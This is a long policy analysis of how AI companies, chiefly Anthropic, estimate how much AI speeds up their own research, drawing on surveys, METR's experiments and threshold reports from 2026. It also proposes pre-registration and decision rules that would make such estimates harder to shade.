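A company whose staff are four times as productive could therefore report a speedup above or below 2 from the same survey answers, just by choosing a different value for a quantity that nobody has measured well.

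Other estimates of the labour uplift needed for a doubling vary even more. Kwa (2026) puts it at about 3.5, using the same exponent of 0.55 but only the first step of the formula, so its figure is for a doubling of research progress alone. Greenblatt says a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Cotra started from 4 to 9 and raised the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

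Anthropic's figure is far higher. Its system card for Mythos Preview estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift that staff had reported, or about fortyfold. In Greenblatt's formula, that implies an *a* of about 0.25, below the lowest value he considers plausible. With his preferred 0.55, a fortyfold acceleration would make progress more than five times as fast.

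Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate, but acknowledged that Anthropic might have meant something different. If its staff were mostly giving impressions, Anthropic might expect them to answer 40 when progress had doubled, and the true labour acceleration at that point could be much lower. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published its method.

A developer could understate its speedup more through the conversion than through the survey. Anthropic's requirement is more than eleven times Kwa's, and few readers would notice the change in a technical assumption. That does not mean Anthropic chose its assumption to understate the speedup. Its conclusion at the time, that the overall multiple was below 2, also follows from Greenblatt's preferred exponent, even if the fourfold uplift is accurate.

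### METR's experiments with developers

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own uplift comes from an experiment METR ran in early 2025. According to a summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 real tasks on software they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, according to the abstract that Willison quoted, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

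The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The experiment was small and the tools are now obsolete, but it is still useful evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping at all, even just after finishing the work.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were within the margin of error of no effect. METR concluded that the results were an unreliable measure of the true speedup, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

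Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, for fear that METR would assign those tasks to the group without AI. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Some who took part were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

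AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so the measured speedup was probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable" for that reason, and because developers often run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to record how long each task takes.

A different choice of tasks would have given a higher figure. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer with the highest estimated speedup. The 12% figure is more informative than the 25% figure, because developers made their predictions before METR assigned the tasks, whereas the highest of 57 estimates partly reflects good luck.

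Nobody in this experiment wanted a low number. An AI company that ran the same trial could get one honestly, and a company that wanted one would only have to let its staff choose the tasks. Either could present the result as stronger evidence than a survey, because METR's method, random assignment, has a deservedly good reputation.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In February 2026, Anthropic used a survey of 16 staff as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate its research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several weaknesses in the survey, most of which could have made the model look less capable.

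The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have picked it. METR considered this a significant problem for a survey meant to show that a risk was very low, and recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

Anthropic also told staff at the top of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. It described the table containing the key question as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it was reasonable to mention the purpose, but that the wording might nudge people towards low answers.

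Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

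Checking only the answers that imply high risk can bias a survey even if every correction is right. Suppose that 4 of 16 people believe a model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Three of the four believers and three of the other 12 then answer yes, for a total of six. If the company checks only those six, it corrects the three mistaken answers and reports three believers, missing the one who answered no. This is closer to the true number than six was, but checking everyone would have given the correct count of four.

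METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened before, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

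The fourfold uplift came from the larger poll in March 2026, in which Anthropic asked staff to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. If staff followed that instruction, they were estimating something close to the uplift on old tasks, which is normally the lowest of METR's three measures. But METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may think of their current tasks instead, which would make their answers too high.

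Greenblatt thought a fourfold serial acceleration very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He believed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. He also complained that readers could not tell what Anthropic had asked or how long people had spent answering. Anthropic later published more about the method in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

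With *a* at 0.55, Greenblatt's 1.55 implies that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast, and the poll result implies almost 1.8 times. The two sides disagreed sharply about how productive Anthropic's staff were, but neither figure for overall progress would have crossed a trigger at 2.

Greenblatt's formula converts the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in October into an overall speedup of 1.7, 2.9 or 4.1, depending on which of his three exponents is used. To match METR's estimate that progress had about doubled, *a* would have to be about 0.37.

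Several explanations could reconcile an uplift of 12 with a doubling. Staff may have overestimated their uplift by a factor of two or more. Labour may contribute less to progress than Greenblatt supposes. Or Cotra may be right that a company needs an ever larger uplift to keep up the same pace, in which case 12 is close to what she would expect. The comparison is also rough, because METR's baseline includes months when AI was already helping a little.

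### Estimating uplift from code output

Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from Anthropic's count of merged code, which rose eightfold. The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful and concise as the old, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does not speed up the rest of their work. In the simplest model, the uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, which is usually the most disputed assumption in such models. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend much less time coding and much more on everything else. To produce eight times as much code in the little coding time left, they would have to code about 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend most of the day coding and need to code only about five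 times as fast to produce the same amount. The uplift is about 2.8 in the first case and 2.9 in the second.

The estimate depends much more on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but is quite uncertain about it. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

AI might also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a rough middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to a 4.4-fold one. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift is then between 1.84 and 2.08. If half of the remaining code were also useless for research, the simple model would give an uplift of about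 1.5.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since then. AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The result also depends on who is counted. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who have contributed code in the past year. If sales staff began writing small programs with AI, they would probably lower the average even if researchers worked as fast as before. Kwa thinks changes in who contributes are unlikely to have mattered much so far, but a company could defend either including or excluding such people.

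### When reported uplift falls

Some of the largest known errors in these estimates have been overestimates, even though nobody was trying to stay above a trigger. The developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In its survey of 349 workers, METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that each contribution was smaller than people had first thought, or different. Anthropic noted that it had checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

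A company that improves its surveys should often expect its speedup estimates to fall. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the staff who use the tools. Both changes are sensible, and METR expects the first to lower the estimates.

Suppose a company reports an uplift of 3 in March, based on a question about speed. In September it follows METR's advice, asks about value instead, and reports 2. If the uplift in value was 1.5 in March, it has risen by a third, even though the published number has fallen by a third. A rule that applied at a labour uplift of 2.5 would have covered the company in March but not in September.

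A company could publish this September report to correct an inflated figure or to escape the rule. Either way, it could cite METR's advice, and it would be right that the new question is better.

Smaller changes are even harder to judge. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group in its survey, perhaps because they knew that developers had overestimated their speed in 2025. A company could mention that overestimate at the start of its own survey. This might make answers more accurate or too cautious, and METR could not tell for certain which had happened with its own staff.

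The company could make the change easier to interpret by asking the same people both the old and new questions in September. If they answered 4 on speed and 2 on value, readers would know that reported speed had risen and that the fall from 3 to 2 came from the new question, but they still wouldn't know why the company had changed the question.

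## Anthropic's twofold threshold and its 2026 reports

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. On 10 November, it declared that it had met its threshold for AI research and development. This is the only documented case of a company reporting a speedup multiple close to its own numerical trigger. How much the case shows about the effect of triggers depends partly on what Anthropic had to lose by meeting the threshold.

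### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic lists five things it will do at this level. Three are the logging, security projects and reviewed risk reports described earlier. The fourth is to assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and to try to defeat its own auditing methods to see how well they work. The fifth is to improve its internal testing until its staff are better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report such workarounds.

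None of this stops Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The plans mainly require money and staff time. Anthropic sets them out more fully in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets on which it will grade itself.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter than these plans. A developer above the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that using or stealing its models would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Internal controls should also hold against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

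Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But once Anthropic declares the threshold met, anyone can ask whether the company meets the standard it recommends to others, which could be more awkward for it than the extra work.

The two firmer duties, outside review and delay, probably added little pressure in 2026. Anthropic was already letting METR examine its research. The duty to delay depends on a clear lead, which would have been hard to show when OpenAI was also describing rapid acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes.

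In the lying-cost model, *C* was therefore modest for Anthropic and mostly reputational. Good behaviour at this threshold would be weak evidence of how a company would behave under a law that imposed a pause at the same multiple.

Anthropic also suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible. In the model, this would make each misreport smaller without necessarily making misreporting rarer. With *C* at 10 and *k* at 500, companies under-report multiples that are up to 0.2 above the threshold. If the consequences were split equally between two thresholds, companies would under-report multiples up to 0.14 above each, so the two ranges together would be wider than the original one.

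### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in mid-August. Among the changes since its previous report, Anthropic listed the latest version of the threshold, which had taken effect on 8 July. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor presumably referred to overall progress, since Anthropic's staff had already estimated a fourfold labour uplift in March.

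The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated its figure of 1.97 from one indicator in this version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions put the most likely multiple below 2, but someone who read only the public sentence could reasonably think Anthropic had ruled out a doubling. If the company privately gave a doubling a one-in-three chance, it would be presenting as settled a conclusion it thought had only a two-in-three chance of being right.

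Confidentiality explains this difference less well than it explains other redactions. A rival could learn something useful from details of Anthropic's training methods, but much less from knowing that a doubling was plausible. A simpler explanation is that someone shortened a long discussion to one sentence and dropped the qualification, as authors often do even when they have no trigger to avoid.

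In its review of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. So even if Anthropic's public wording was too confident, it did not hide an emergency.

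METR's judgement also doesn't mean that Anthropic broke its policy. The company meets the threshold when it determines that it has observed, or expects, a doubling. The definition has no figure for how likely the doubling must be, so Anthropic could have agreed with METR that a crossing was plausible and still concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than its best public one, that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it could have kept private,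 assuming it had not left out the worst.

These two disclosures are evidence that Anthropic does not generally conceal information. They are weaker evidence that it reports the speedup figure accurately, because neither involved a number close to a trigger.

Anthropic's next public figures were also lower than its private estimate. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and the Haiku estimate of about 1.7 left out recent internal models. Both figures are compatible with a true multiple near 2, but someone who read only the public documents that autumn would have come away with a lower figure than Anthropic's staff had in August.

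### METR's estimate

METR published its own assessment on 5 November, after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It compared growth in Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was that the index grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

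| METR's calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers statistical error in the main analysis, while the wider range shows how the estimate varies when the analysis changes. Even the narrower interval is too wide to show whether Anthropic's multiple is above or below 2. If the true multiple is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and its distribution above 1.9 follows half of a bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that it is 2 or more.

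Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 could matter for the threshold, because Anthropic defines it by the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose AI. If Anthropic means the whole industry's, the lower figure may be more relevant.

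METR's tentative 80% share for AI matters because Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. The first is double the historical baseline, and the estimate of 1.9 is close to meeting it if AI contributed little before October 2025.

The second condition, double the pace expected today without AI, is harder to meet. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have risen to 1.18, and

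1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

Overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for the same share to produce a doubling. That is within METR's interval but near the top.

AI was probably already helping a little during METR's baseline period, and accounting for that help raises the results. If AI had made progress in that period 10% faster, Anthropic's current pace would be 2.1 times the old pace without AI, enough to meet the first condition. It would still be only about 1.7 times the pace expected today without AI.

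Cotra read the same assessment and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The published numbers alone do not show that a doubling was observed under both conditions. But the definition also includes expected progress, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

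The redacted evidence might also support a higher figure. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than its public one.

METR gave reasons the figures could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic might be closer to automating its research than they suggest, or the historical pace might have been unusually slow, which would inflate the multiple. Anthropic's models were approaching the maximum scores on many benchmarks. The index also consists of well-specified tasks, which may not reflect the broader abilities that matter for the threshold.

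The evidence was clearer on Anthropic's other route to the threshold, full replacement of its research staff. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions could come soon. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold therefore depended on the twofold test.

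### The November filings

Cotra reported that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card. The next day, it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

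Anthropic made the declaration a day after it released the new models. The order probably made no difference, because crossing the threshold rarely restricts releases under Anthropic's policy.

The phrase "may imminently meet" is hard to reconcile with the definition. A company that expects to double its pace soon has already met the threshold, because expected progress counts. The phrase makes sense if Anthropic thought a doubling was possible but did not yet expect one, or if it had not finished its assessment. Anthropic probably learned little about its pace of research in the few days before the amended filing, and may instead have reached a decision it had been considering for some time.

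METR may have influenced that decision. It had finished its work in October, and Anthropic must have seen METR's draft before publication to redact it. Anthropic therefore probably knew METR's conclusions when it made the first filing. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have declared the threshold met without them.

The distinction between observed and expected progress could make the August and November statements consistent. If the true multiple was 1.8 in mid-July, a little below Anthropic's central estimate, and rose by 0.05 a month, it would reach 2 in mid-November. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then have been correct in August, and in early November a doubling would have been close but not yet observed.

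But in this example, an accurate four-month forecast in July would also have predicted the doubling. The definition already counted expected progress then, so Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August. It might not have done so because it expected the acceleration to stall, because it was looking only a month or two ahead, or because it focused on what it had already observed. The first would be a sincere but mistaken forecast. The other two would be choices about how to apply the rule, and both would have helped the company stay below the threshold.

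Anthropic's internal forecasts could help distinguish these reasons. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's performance, according to a passage from METR's assessment that Mowshowitz quotes. If Anthropic's July forecasts already implied a doubling, its August statement would be hard to defend under its own definition. If its forecasts implied a doubling only after new results in September or October, the delay would reflect new information. METR could not publish the details of the forecasts it saw.

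Anthropic was also addressing different readers. The risk of investor lawsuits gives its lawyers a strong reason to disclose a crossing that might affect the business, so *k* is high for a securities filing, as it was for French payroll records. But the filings also came almost three months after the risk report, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of legal penalties from that of newer evidence.

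### Whether the August wording was shaded

Whether Anthropic shaded its August wording depends on what it would have written if its central estimate had been just above 2 and it had thought that figure more likely too low than too high. To be equally blunt, Anthropic would have had to write that AI had made its research more than twice as fast. If it would instead have written "around 2, with considerable uncertainty", the August wording was shaded.

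The November filing is the closest thing to a test of this. When Anthropic placed itself above the line, it added that it expected the doubling but had not observed it. When it placed itself below the line, it did not mention that it might already be above. Shading would produce this pattern. But the difference is suggestive at most, because the November qualification was accurate and useful to investors, and a filing for a share sale is normally worded more carefully than a summary of a risk report.

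The previous risk report also made the risk look smaller, by overlooking acceleration before full automation, an omission that METR criticised. If mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, two in a row would favour the company a quarter of the time. METR is also more likely to look for understated risks than overstated ones, which makes the pattern even weaker evidence of bias.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence against a deliberate attempt to mislead. The evaluators began work two days before Axios covered the August report, and Anthropic gave them the private version, where they could find the missing qualification. It also gave METR the internal report for a separate review of the section on misalignment, which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote. At least 200 employees could also compare the two versions. If Anthropic had intended the public wording to deceive, it would have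 been taking a considerable risk.

The private wording seems to have become public through METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, and it redacted heavily in the accompanying assessment. Yet it apparently allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic had privately considered a multiple above 2 plausible. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was not trying to hide the discrepancy in November, but weaker evidence about the intent behind the August report.

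Then Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, although the published evidence left room to argue that it hadn't. It could have cited METR's central estimate of 1.9, the figure of 1.4 for all developers, or the second condition in its own definition. A company determined to stay below the threshold would probably have cited at least one of them. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome a declaration that AI was accelerating its research. Its incentives, as well as its evidence, may have changed between August and November.

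Someone could make a low estimate in the summer of 2026 without having a threshold to avoid. Greenblatt, who had none, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. If independent researchers underestimated the speedup by more than Anthropic did, the company's doubts about its own estimate could easily have been sincere.

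Honest uncertainty is a good explanation for the private estimate of just under 2, and a delay between evidence and decision could explain why Anthropic waited until November. Neither explains why the public version was more confident than the private one. Shading, intentional or not, could have caused that difference, but so could careless summarising. Dated drafts of the August report might show which it was, if they recorded when the editors removed the qualification and what reason they gave.

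## Fixing the method and the decision rule in advance

A company can't pick the method that gives the lowest multiple if it has to name its method before it sees any results. Pre-registration means filing a time-stamped plan for a measurement and its analysis before the results are known. Medical researchers and economists already do this for many experiments. An AI company would file its plan with a regulator and then report whatever number the plan produced.

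In the earlier example, the true multiple was 2.1, and a team that reported the lowest of five independent estimates published about 1.75 on average. If it had named one of the five in advance, it would have published 2.1 on average. Measurement error could still push its report below 2, but running more analyses would not make that more likely.

### What a speedup protocol would fix

A useful plan has to settle every choice that could move the reported speedup across the regulatory threshold. The example plan below is for a hypothetical company that reports once a year.

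| Choice | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Capability index | Version 2 of a named index, with its benchmarks, test settings and scoring code |
| Baseline dates | 1 March 2024 to 30 September 2025 |
| Cut-off date | 31 December 2027, with a measurement window of the 12 months before it |
| Models that count | Every model that at least 50 research staff used in one week, dated from the first such week |
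| Task frame | 300 tasks drawn at random from all research teams' records, including tasks that staff no longer do by hand |
| Survey | The exact questions and answer options, who receives them, and a rule for following up high and low answers alike |
| Averaging | The median of survey answers, and a straight line fitted to the index scores of all counted models |
| Attribution | A formula for the pace without AI, and the evidence that goes into it |
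| Decision rule | Which figure has to reach 2, and how to calculate its margin of error |
| Public wording | One fixed sentence giving the estimate, its interval and the chance that the true multiple is 2 or more |
| Deviations | A dated log of every departure from the plan, with the reason and the result under the original plan |

The survey entry needs the full wording because small differences can change the answers. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers what "percentage speed-up" they get from AI tools. Someone who now finishes a task in half the time could answer 50%, because the task takes 50% less time, or 100%, because they work twice as fast.

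Keeping the wording the same also makes trends easier to interpret. METR asked technical workers the same question about two years, and they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. A change in wording can't explain the rise, though the workers were recalling the earlier year and both estimates may be too high.

The log of deviations is for problems that nobody foresaw. Suppose the answers to one benchmark leak online and the company drops that benchmark, which lowers the multiple from 2.05 to 1.95. Dropping a leaked benchmark is reasonable, but readers should know that doing so kept the company below the threshold.

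Setting the plan early enough is harder for an AI company than for someone planning an experiment. *Screening p-Hackers*, a 2021 paper on selective analysis, points out that pre-registration doesn't work for studies of existing data, because researchers may have looked at the data before they registered. An AI company tests its models constantly and already knows all its baseline scores. It therefore has to set the plan before it trains the models it will measure.

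Even then, the company will have forecasts. If it expects to gain 30 points next year and could defend a baseline of either 14 or 16 points a year, it knows that choosing 14 will give a multiple of about 2.1 and choosing 16 will give about 1.9. The regulator should therefore choose the baseline and the other entries whose effect a company can predict, ideally the same ones for every company. If a plan is confidential, the regulator can hold it privately and publish it later. The main registry for economics experiments already lets researchers keep their plans private until a set date.

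### Evidence from medicine and economics

Large trials of heart-disease treatments in the United States became much less likely to report success around the time trial registration began. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

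Researchers had registered all the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name a primary outcome, such as deaths from heart disease, before they knew the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have chosen the primary outcome afterwards, those 12 might have looked successful.

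The comparison can't establish that registration caused the change, because other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary medical care had improved, which makes it harder to detect an added benefit from a new treatment, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials used tougher comparison treatments, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

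Registration does little if researchers can ignore the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the outcomes its researchers had specified before the trial began, and found that 58 articles had misreported them. The articles left out or demoted about a quarter of the planned primary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

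The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles broke. Some of the misreporting was probably careless, and the count doesn't show how often it made a treatment look better. But making a plan public was clearly not enough to ensure that researchers followed it.

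Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the change, and they declared two outcomes that they had added to their own study. A speedup protocol could likewise accept declared deviations. Checking would also be far more manageable, since each trial took one to seven hours to assess and only a few companies would file speedup reports.

The level of detail in the plan seems to matter too. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised experiments in economics. They looked for bunching just past the conventional cut-off for statistical significance, where results are easier to publish. Researchers had registered 83 of the experiments before they ended, but only 44 of those had a detailed analysis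 plan.

Registration alone made no measurable difference. But among registered experiments with a detailed plan, the share of results near the cut-off that were statistically significant was about ten percentage points lower than among those without one. Significant results were 1.4 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when there was a plan, and 2.1 times as likely when there was not.

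Many registrations were too vague to restrict anyone. A researcher might promise to study "health outcomes" and then choose among dozens of them. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that were not in the registration. In a speedup plan, "progress on standard benchmarks" would be just as vague.

This evidence for detailed plans is weaker than the headline difference suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis in advance, and they found no difference at a looser significance cut-off. Experiments with detailed plans also did not do clearly better than experiments with no registration. Careful researchers may be more likely to write detailed plans, in which case forcing everyone to write one might achieve less. Brodeur and colleagues make this point and call it a variant of Goodhart's law.

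### Turning an estimate into a decision

If a plan doesn't say how to treat uncertainty, a company can follow it exactly and still dispute the result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With a threshold of 2, Anthropic has not crossed the line if the rule uses the central estimate or the lower end of the interval, but it has if the rule uses the upper end.

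These rules also give companies different reasons to measure well or badly. The next table shows how often a company would cross a line at 2 under each rule, if its estimates are right on average with normally distributed errors. The standard error, or typical size of those errors, is either 0.3 or 0.15.

| Figure that has to reach 2 | True 1.6, error 0.3 | True 1.6, error 0.15 | True 2.4, error 0.3 | True 2.4, error 0.15 |
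|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of 95% interval | under 1% | under 1% | 27% | 76% |
| Central estimate | 9% | under 1% | 91% | over 99% |
| Upper end of 95% interval | 73% | 24% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a lower-end rule, a company whose true multiple is 2.4 benefits from imprecise measurement. If it halves its error, its chance of crossing the threshold rises from 27% to 76%. It could keep that chance lower by surveying fewer people or testing fewer models, without reporting any false numbers.

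An upper-end rule has the opposite effect. A company at 1.6 can reduce its chance of crossing the threshold from 73% to 24% by halving its error, so it has a good reason to pay for better measurement. But the rule produces many false alarms, since even with the smaller error, the company would wrongly cross about a quarter of the time.

The company might also narrow its reported interval by leaving out some sources of error. METR's interval, for example, leaves out the wider range of results METR got from other methods. A company would prefer the narrower interval under an upper-end rule and the wider one under a lower-end rule, so the plan has to specify which sources of error the interval includes.

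A regulator could choose a rule between these extremes by comparing the harm of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the true multiple is at least 2, *M* the harm from missing a real crossing, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Applying the duties does less expected harm than not applying them if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If missing a crossing is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the duties should apply once the probability of a crossing exceeds 25%. The earlier calculation gave Anthropic about a 40% chance of being at 2 or more, so the duties would have applied. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the level would be 50% and the duties would not have applied.

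Setting the level below 50% still encourages precision. A company with an estimate of 1.85 has a 31% chance of being over the line if its standard error is 0.3, but a 23% chance if the error is 0.2. With a level of 25%, better measurement would keep the company from triggering regulation.

The right level of confidence depends on the duty. Letting an outside evaluator examine the company for a few weeks does little harm if the alarm is false, so a low probability is enough to justify it. A pause in development could cost billions of dollars and give the lead to a less careful competitor, so a regulator would want more confidence before requiring one.

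### Graded duties

Duties could also rise gradually with the multiple instead of all starting at 2. In the lying-cost model, a single step worth 10 million dollars led companies to lower their reports by up to 0.2. Now suppose the duties cost nothing at a multiple of 1.5 and rise steadily to 10 million dollars at 2.5. Lowering the report by an amount *d* saves 10*d* million dollars and, with *k* at 500, costs 250*d*² million. The company stops when a further reduction would cost as much as it saves:

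500*d* = 10, so *d* = 0.02

Nearly every company with a speedup between 1.5 and 2.5 now under-reports it, but only by 0.02. An error that small would rarely matter, and if *k* were the same for every company, the regulator could add 0.02 back.

The German banks show the risk of relying on graded duties alone. Their capital requirements rose gradually with estimated risk, yet they still under-reported that risk. Choosing the most convenient of several models may have cost them very little, which corresponds to a low *k* in this calculation. If *k* were 25 instead of 500, companies would under-report by up to 0.4 even with graded duties. Graded duties would also make under-reporting harder for a regulator to detect, because reports would no longer bunch just below a threshold.

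Grading therefore works best with a fixed method, which makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient analysis. Some duties are also easier to grade than others. A company can search a larger share of its AI activity logs or report more often as its multiple rises, but appointing an external reviewer is all-or-nothing.

### Giving the reported number less weight

If some companies are better than others at shading their numbers, what they report partly reflects that skill. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes how much weight a decision-maker should give to such data. In their model, people manipulate a number more when more depends on it, which makes the number less informative.

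Suppose that before any rule exists, a difference of 1 between two companies' reported multiples means a difference of 1 between their true ones. A regulator who doesn't expect manipulation will give the reports a weight of 1. Companies respond by shading their reports, and the regulator discovers that a reported difference of 1 now means a true difference of much less than 1, so it lowers the weight. This reduces the reward for shading, and the two sides eventually settle at a weight of, say, 0.7.

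Frankel and Kartik prove that the regulator can do better by committing to an even lower weight, such as 0.6. Companies then shade less and their reports become more informative. Once the reports arrive, the regulator will see that a weight of about 0.75 would fit them best. It has to keep the lower weight anyway, because companies would have shaded more if they had expected it to switch.

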